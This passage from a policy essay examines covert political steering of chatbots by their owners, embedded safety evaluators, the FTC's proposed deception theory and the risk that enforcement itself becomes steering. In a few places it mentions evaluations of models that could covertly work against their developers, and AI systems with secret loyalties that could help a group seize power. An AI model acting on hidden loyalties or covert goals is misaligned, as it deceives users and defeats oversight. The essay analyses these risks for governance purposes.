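In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. They are to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they can publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

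By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

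OpenAI signed agreements in November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

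Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms would seriously hinder an engineer who wanted to report that a senior executive had ordered a slant.

None of the published tasks mentions political answers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Covert steering by an owner is the opposite problem, because the model does what its developer wants without users knowing. A model that slanted its answers as its developer intended could pass Apollo's assessment. Transluce's task is more relevant, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own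 tests of post-training and could report that they don't cover neutrality.

A neutrality commitment would fit more naturally into the evaluators' broad role at Anthropic. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that they can check whether a company follows the training and deployment practices it claims to follow. Anthropic would only have to add its promise of balanced answers to the commitments they verify. They would still have trouble detecting tailored answers, because Anthropic doesn't let them see customer data.

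In an earlier review, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have measured that without such access. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. Anthropic would find it harder to use either reason to justify hiding an instruction to favour one side in an election.

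### False confidence

A public commitment could do harm if it makes people less wary. In the worked example earlier, the chance of steering after a clean test was 0.6% with a careless steerer but 4.5% with a careful one, so someone who wrongly assumes a careless steerer will underestimate that chance nearly eightfold. The persuasion experiment suggests a related risk. If people resist a chatbot they believe is biased, a published promise that convinces them it isn't may make them easier to persuade, although the experiment didn't test the effect of reassurance.

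Outside evaluators can make this worse if people assume they have checked everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. In his experience, security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A company that wants to look good can also meet a reporting requirement without respecting its purpose. Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard to game.

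Testers can best guard against false confidence by publishing what they didn't examine alongside what they did. "We found no slant in 500 questions about elections, asked from new accounts" is rightly much less reassuring than "ChatGPT is neutral".

### Would steering just become better hidden?

A commitment might also lead an owner to slant answers through post-training instead of the system prompt. xAI appears to have stopped publishing its prompt changes, which could reflect this shift, or the company may have neglected to update the record.

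The main reply is that hidden channels are slower, cost more and involve more people. An owner can't retrain a model overnight, so a sudden scandal would usually be over before the new answers were ready. Retraining can also change answers on other subjects, where a tester might notice. And if the steering takes twenty people rather than one, somebody is much more likely to object.

This is a good reply, but fewer attempts don't necessarily mean less steering. Suppose a commitment prevents ten prompt edits that would each have lasted a week, but one of the owners slants a model in post-training instead. If people use that model for a year, they get slanted answers for 52 weeks instead of ten. The commitment would still have stopped the steering that is easiest to do on impulse, which is what most of the known cases look like.

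The reply also depends on AI companies continuing to need many people. Amodei says AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI is the main reason progress has sped up since the summer of 2026. If models prepare the training data, write the instructions and evaluate the results, an owner who wants slanted answers may need three people instead of twenty. If each person still has a 10% chance of objecting, the probability that at least one objects falls from 88% to 27%.

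Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and that systems with secret loyalties could help it do so. Such a system wouldn't need to slant any political answers before the group acted, so testing it against a neutrality commitment might reveal nothing. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced ones with multiple stakeholders, and having governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would limit what one hidden loyalty could achieve and give auditors other systems to compare with a suspicious one, although the comparison would be less useful if the suppliers had all built on the same model.

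## Who can enforce the commitment, and can enforcement itself become steering?

Embedded evaluators see only what an AI company agrees to show them, and they can respond to a breach only by publishing it. A government agency can demand the company's records, question its executives under oath and seek an order against it. Investigators with those powers could find out who edited a system prompt and why, which outsiders can almost never do. But they would also have to decide which answers count as slanted, which would give the government a way to influence the answers.

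### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can apply it to a company's voluntary promises. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC has to show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. "Material" means that it matters to the consumer's decision.

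Suppose a developer promises that nobody at the company will secretly instruct its chatbot to favour a side on pending legislation, and the owner then has a line against a tax bill secretly added to the system prompt. The promise is a representation, and users can't see the line that makes it false. The FTC would also have to show that the promise affects whether people use or pay for the chatbot, perhaps with a survey or the developer's own advertising. It wouldn't have to prove that the owner meant to deceive anyone.

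The FTC doesn't pursue puffery, meaning boasts that nobody can objectively verify. "Our assistant seeks the truth" is probably puffery. If a promise is specific enough for two strangers to agree that it was broken, it can also be enforced. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to recommend vaguer wording.

The FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine for a first deceptive claim, although violating the order later can be expensive. An owner might therefore fear the investigation more than the penalty.

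### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would apply this law to AI companies that distort answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. In the simplest case, given in Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026), a company promises neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot towards liberal views. The FTC's theory also covers companies that never promised neutrality.

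PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's draft policy statement cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", comparable language from OpenAI, and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from this marketing that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, the best output their technology and resources allow. It adds that people have learned to trust these systems, citing a developer's finding that consumers accept answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The FTC concludes from both that a reasonable user expects accuracy unless told otherwise. A developer that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal would violate that expectation.

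The main example in the FTC's proposed policy statement is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". The FTC considers the motive irrelevant. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists changes made in response to political or public pressure among the conduct that could raise concerns. Read literally, the proposed statement would cover a developer that quietly softened its answers about the president to please the White House.

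The FTC doesn't treat hallucinations, the false statements a model makes because of its technical limits, as deception in themselves, though a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The FTC also acknowledges, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, that users can ask for something other than the truth, such as entertainment. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), companies could still block content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, or limit answers to prevent cyberattacks.

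Because honest error is excluded, every case would depend on proving intent. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test for separating an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The left-leaning slant that 10,000 Americans perceived in most models would not be enough without emails, approval records or testimony showing that someone intended it.

### Disclosure as a cure

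A company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what its system is designed to do. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) says the disclosure has to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Arnold & Porter says a disclosure may not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service, or if it appears only once and later marketing gives people the impression that they are getting the most accurate answer possible.

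The rule as framed therefore applies to hidden slant but not to disclosed slant. Two chatbots might both answer every climate question from the oil industry's point of view. One developer says so in a line above the chat box, while the other advertises impartial answers. Only the second developer would break the rule under the FTC's theory, even though both chatbots give identical answers.

This suits a neutrality commitment, which targets secret influence. A mixed message is harder to judge. When xAI advertised Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, it disclosed some kind of slant but also promised evidence-based answers. Users could reasonably think the slant affected Grok's opinions but not its factual claims.

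The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not settled policy. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 7 July as a proposal with no effective date, and comments closed on 31 July. By early September, PYMNTS was reporting that the FTC had neither finalised it nor said when it might, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Adopting it wouldn't create new legal duties. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency gives. A court would still have to decide whether Section 5 covers this conduct.

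### Colorado and the claim of preemption

The FTC wrote the draft because President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed it to explain when the FTC Act preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

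The FTC is concerned that a developer might quietly adjust its model's predictions to reduce the risk of being held liable when a customer uses the model and the results differ by race or sex. A bank that thought it was buying the best available forecast of who would repay a loan would then get an adjusted forecast instead. According to an FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this may be deception even if the developer was trying to comply with state law.

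xAI sued to block Colorado's original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. Colorado's legislature replaced it in May with one that takes effect in January 2027, but PPC Land quotes the FTC as saying that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, weakens its case for preemption. If disclosure prevents deception, a developer can adjust its model for Colorado, tell its customers, and obey both laws. Steptoe describes this as at least one way to comply. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the federal one by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully, but no court has accepted this argument. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, thinks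 the FTC doesn't meaningfully argue for preemption at all, even though its theory of deception is fairly aggressive. The order may therefore have created a new reason to sue AI companies, although it was meant to free them from regulation.

Consumer advocates also dispute the premise that correcting a model makes it less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely treating any attempt to address discrimination as ideological bias. A hiring model trained on the decisions of managers who underrated women would underrate women too, and correcting it would improve its predictions. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), from the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, objects more generally that no "unaltered" output exists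 to serve as a baseline. This objection is right, so the baseline has to be a norm that the developer has stated.

### Can a court enforce a promise of balance?

In 2004, the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, uses this episode to argue that the FTC can't enforce AI companies' claims of fairness either. It adds that the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia for objectivity, even though the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" in 1922, a more explicit claim than most AI marketing makes.

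Their constitutional argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case in which Texas defended a law meant to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives on social media. The Court said it was not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't avoid this problem by claiming to enforce a company's promise of objectivity, because it would have to decide what counts as objective to judge whether the company kept that promise. They accept that the FTC can act on claims that are easy to disprove. In a 1967 case, for example, it found that a publisher had falsely advertised that readers of a health book would be able to prevent most diseases.

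This is a strong argument against enforcing a promise of balanced answers, but a much weaker one against enforcing a promise about the company's own conduct. "We publish every instruction in our system prompt" is either true or false, and an investigator could check it by comparing the published text with the company's records, without reading any political answers. Szóka and colleagues themselves say that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. A developer that wants its commitment to have legal force should therefore make specific promises about instructions, approvals and disclosure, as well as describing good answers.

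Explicit promises would also spare the FTC from relying on implied ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, examined what the major AI providers have told the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. Sayyed (2026) is more sympathetic, agreeing that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers have given it unexpected objectives. But he objects that the FTC infers a sweeping promise from marketing language, much of which would count as puffery under the agency's own 1983 policy.

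### Purchasers, states, customers and staff

The federal government can set terms as a customer that it couldn't easily impose as a regulator. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so the order also treats disclosed slant more leniently than hidden slant. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation about their models. The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer that retrains its main model to win a contract changes the answers for everyone who uses that model.

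State attorneys general enforce their states' laws against deception, and their priorities differ. In February 2026, Connecticut's attorney general said in a memorandum that antidiscrimination law applies to algorithms just as it does to human decisions. A developer could face one attorney general who objects to an adjustment and another who objects to its absence.

Business customers whose contracts include the commitment could sue over a breach without proving deception. Rival developers could sue over false advertising, and they have the skill to test a competitor's answers. Employees can't bring a case under Section 5, but they can tell an investigator which records to ask for.

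So far, these powers have produced very little action on political slant. The AI cases the FTC cites in its draft concern claims about what a product can do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. In September 2026, a person with knowledge of the matter said the FTC had opened a broad investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency plans to demand information and seek testimony from executives. The source expected the investigation to look at harm from rogue AI systems and did not mention slant.

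### When the enforcer has a side

The clearest official attempt to punish companies for their chatbots' political answers came from Missouri, and it makes a weak case for enforcement. In July 2025, the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive under Missouri's consumer law and demanded internal records. But no official statistic ranks presidents on antisemitism, so a developer couldn't have looked up the correct order. Bailey wrote to Microsoft even though its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents in the test he relied on. He left for the FBI that September, and his inquiry doesn't seem to have led to a lawsuit.

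An official who can treat an unflattering opinion as fraud can use the power to enforce neutrality to steer a model's answers. Executive Order 14319 shows how this can happen through definitions. It says models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it gives no right-wing dogma as an example. It defines DEI to include incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into a model's answers.

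A user might ask a chatbot whether American employers treat Black applicants worse. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious CVs and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A chatbot that reported this would meet the order's requirement to be truthful, but an official could say that it had incorporated a forbidden concept. The developer can't know which principle the official will cite, and may decide that a blander answer is safer.

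Officials can get this result without ordering it. Suppose accidental slant varies from one update to the next along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A regulator opens an inquiry whenever answers lean more than five points to the left, and ignores slant to the right. A developer that aims for balance will face an inquiry after about 16% of its updates, but one that aims five points to the right will face an inquiry after only about 2%. If the regulator treated both directions alike, the same shift would raise the figure from about 32% to 52%. One-sided enforcement can therefore move the answers even if every inquiry is justified, and no document would record an instruction to move them.

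Groups with very different politics have made this complaint about the FTC's draft. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the draft would let the FTC decide which views are truthful and which are misleading. EFF, the digital-rights group, describes the 2025 order as an attempt to "strong-arm AI companies into modifying their models". *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that defends free enterprise, quotes a lawyer who warned of a "Federal Truth Commission". The FTC's membership adds to the worry. Both commissioners who approved the draft were Republicans, because Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025.

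The government replies that developers had already built ideology into their models, so officials are removing a slant, not adding one. Some good evidence supports this. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures with the wrong race or sex, which the 2025 order cites as an example of putting DEI ahead of accuracy. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. A developer's undisclosed choice had distorted factual output, which is very close to what the FTC describes. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* mentions a later complaint that Gemini named several Republican senators, and no Democrats, as violating its hate speech policies. One list doesn't show that Google intended the result, but it helps explain why conservatives don't want to leave neutrality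 to the developers.

This reply justifies investigating developers but not letting the government write the definition, because officials have as much to gain from a favourable chatbot as owners do. The FTC's draft covers political pressure, so the agency could in principle act against a developer that had slanted its answers under pressure from the White House. But commissioners whom the president can dismiss are unlikely to bring that case.

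### Safeguards against capture

Some safeguards would make it harder for officials to use enforcement this way, though each has an obvious way round it.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer defines neutrality before any dispute | An official inventing a standard to fit an answer he dislikes | They press the developer to amend the definition |
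| Several independent testers | One friendly tester deciding the verdict | They fund or threaten several testers |
| Published questions and methods | A verdict based on a few chosen questions | They publicise only the results they like |
| Disclosure of government requests | Private pressure to change answers | They hint, or make the request secret by law |

If a company publishes a dated definition of neutrality, an enforcer can only ask whether the company followed it. Under such a rule, Bailey would have had to point to a sentence in a company's published norms that the company violated when its AI ranked Trump low. The company might publish a slanted definition, but users could read it and choose a competitor.

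Having several testers helps mainly if their politics differ. Suppose each of three testers catches 80% of real breaches and accuses 10% of innocent systems, and a finding requires two of them to agree. If their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% of breaches, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. If a government captures one tester and has it accuse every system, the false alarm rate rises to 19%, but a finding still requires agreement from a tester the government doesn't control. Published methods help people identify which tester is the outlier.

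Disclosing government requests does the most to expose steering by a state. Google has published figures on government requests to remove content since 2010, and AI developers could do the same for requests to change answers. A useful log would give the date, the requesting office, the exact words of the request and the developer's response. It should cover phone calls and meetings as well as formal orders, because informal pressure is hard to prove afterwards. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts, the Supreme Court dismissed the claims in 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own judgment, had caused specific removals. A dated log, combined with an archive of answers, would let people see whether answers changed just after a request.

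A developer that discloses a request may annoy the official who made it and could lose a contract, but the FTC's theory gives it a legal reason to disclose anyway. If secretly changing answers under political pressure deceives consumers, and clear disclosure cures the deception, then the safest course is to tell users about the change and who requested it. If a law forbids naming the request, the developer could still publish how many such orders it has received, where the law allows it. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance would be easier to accept if the company published such a count.
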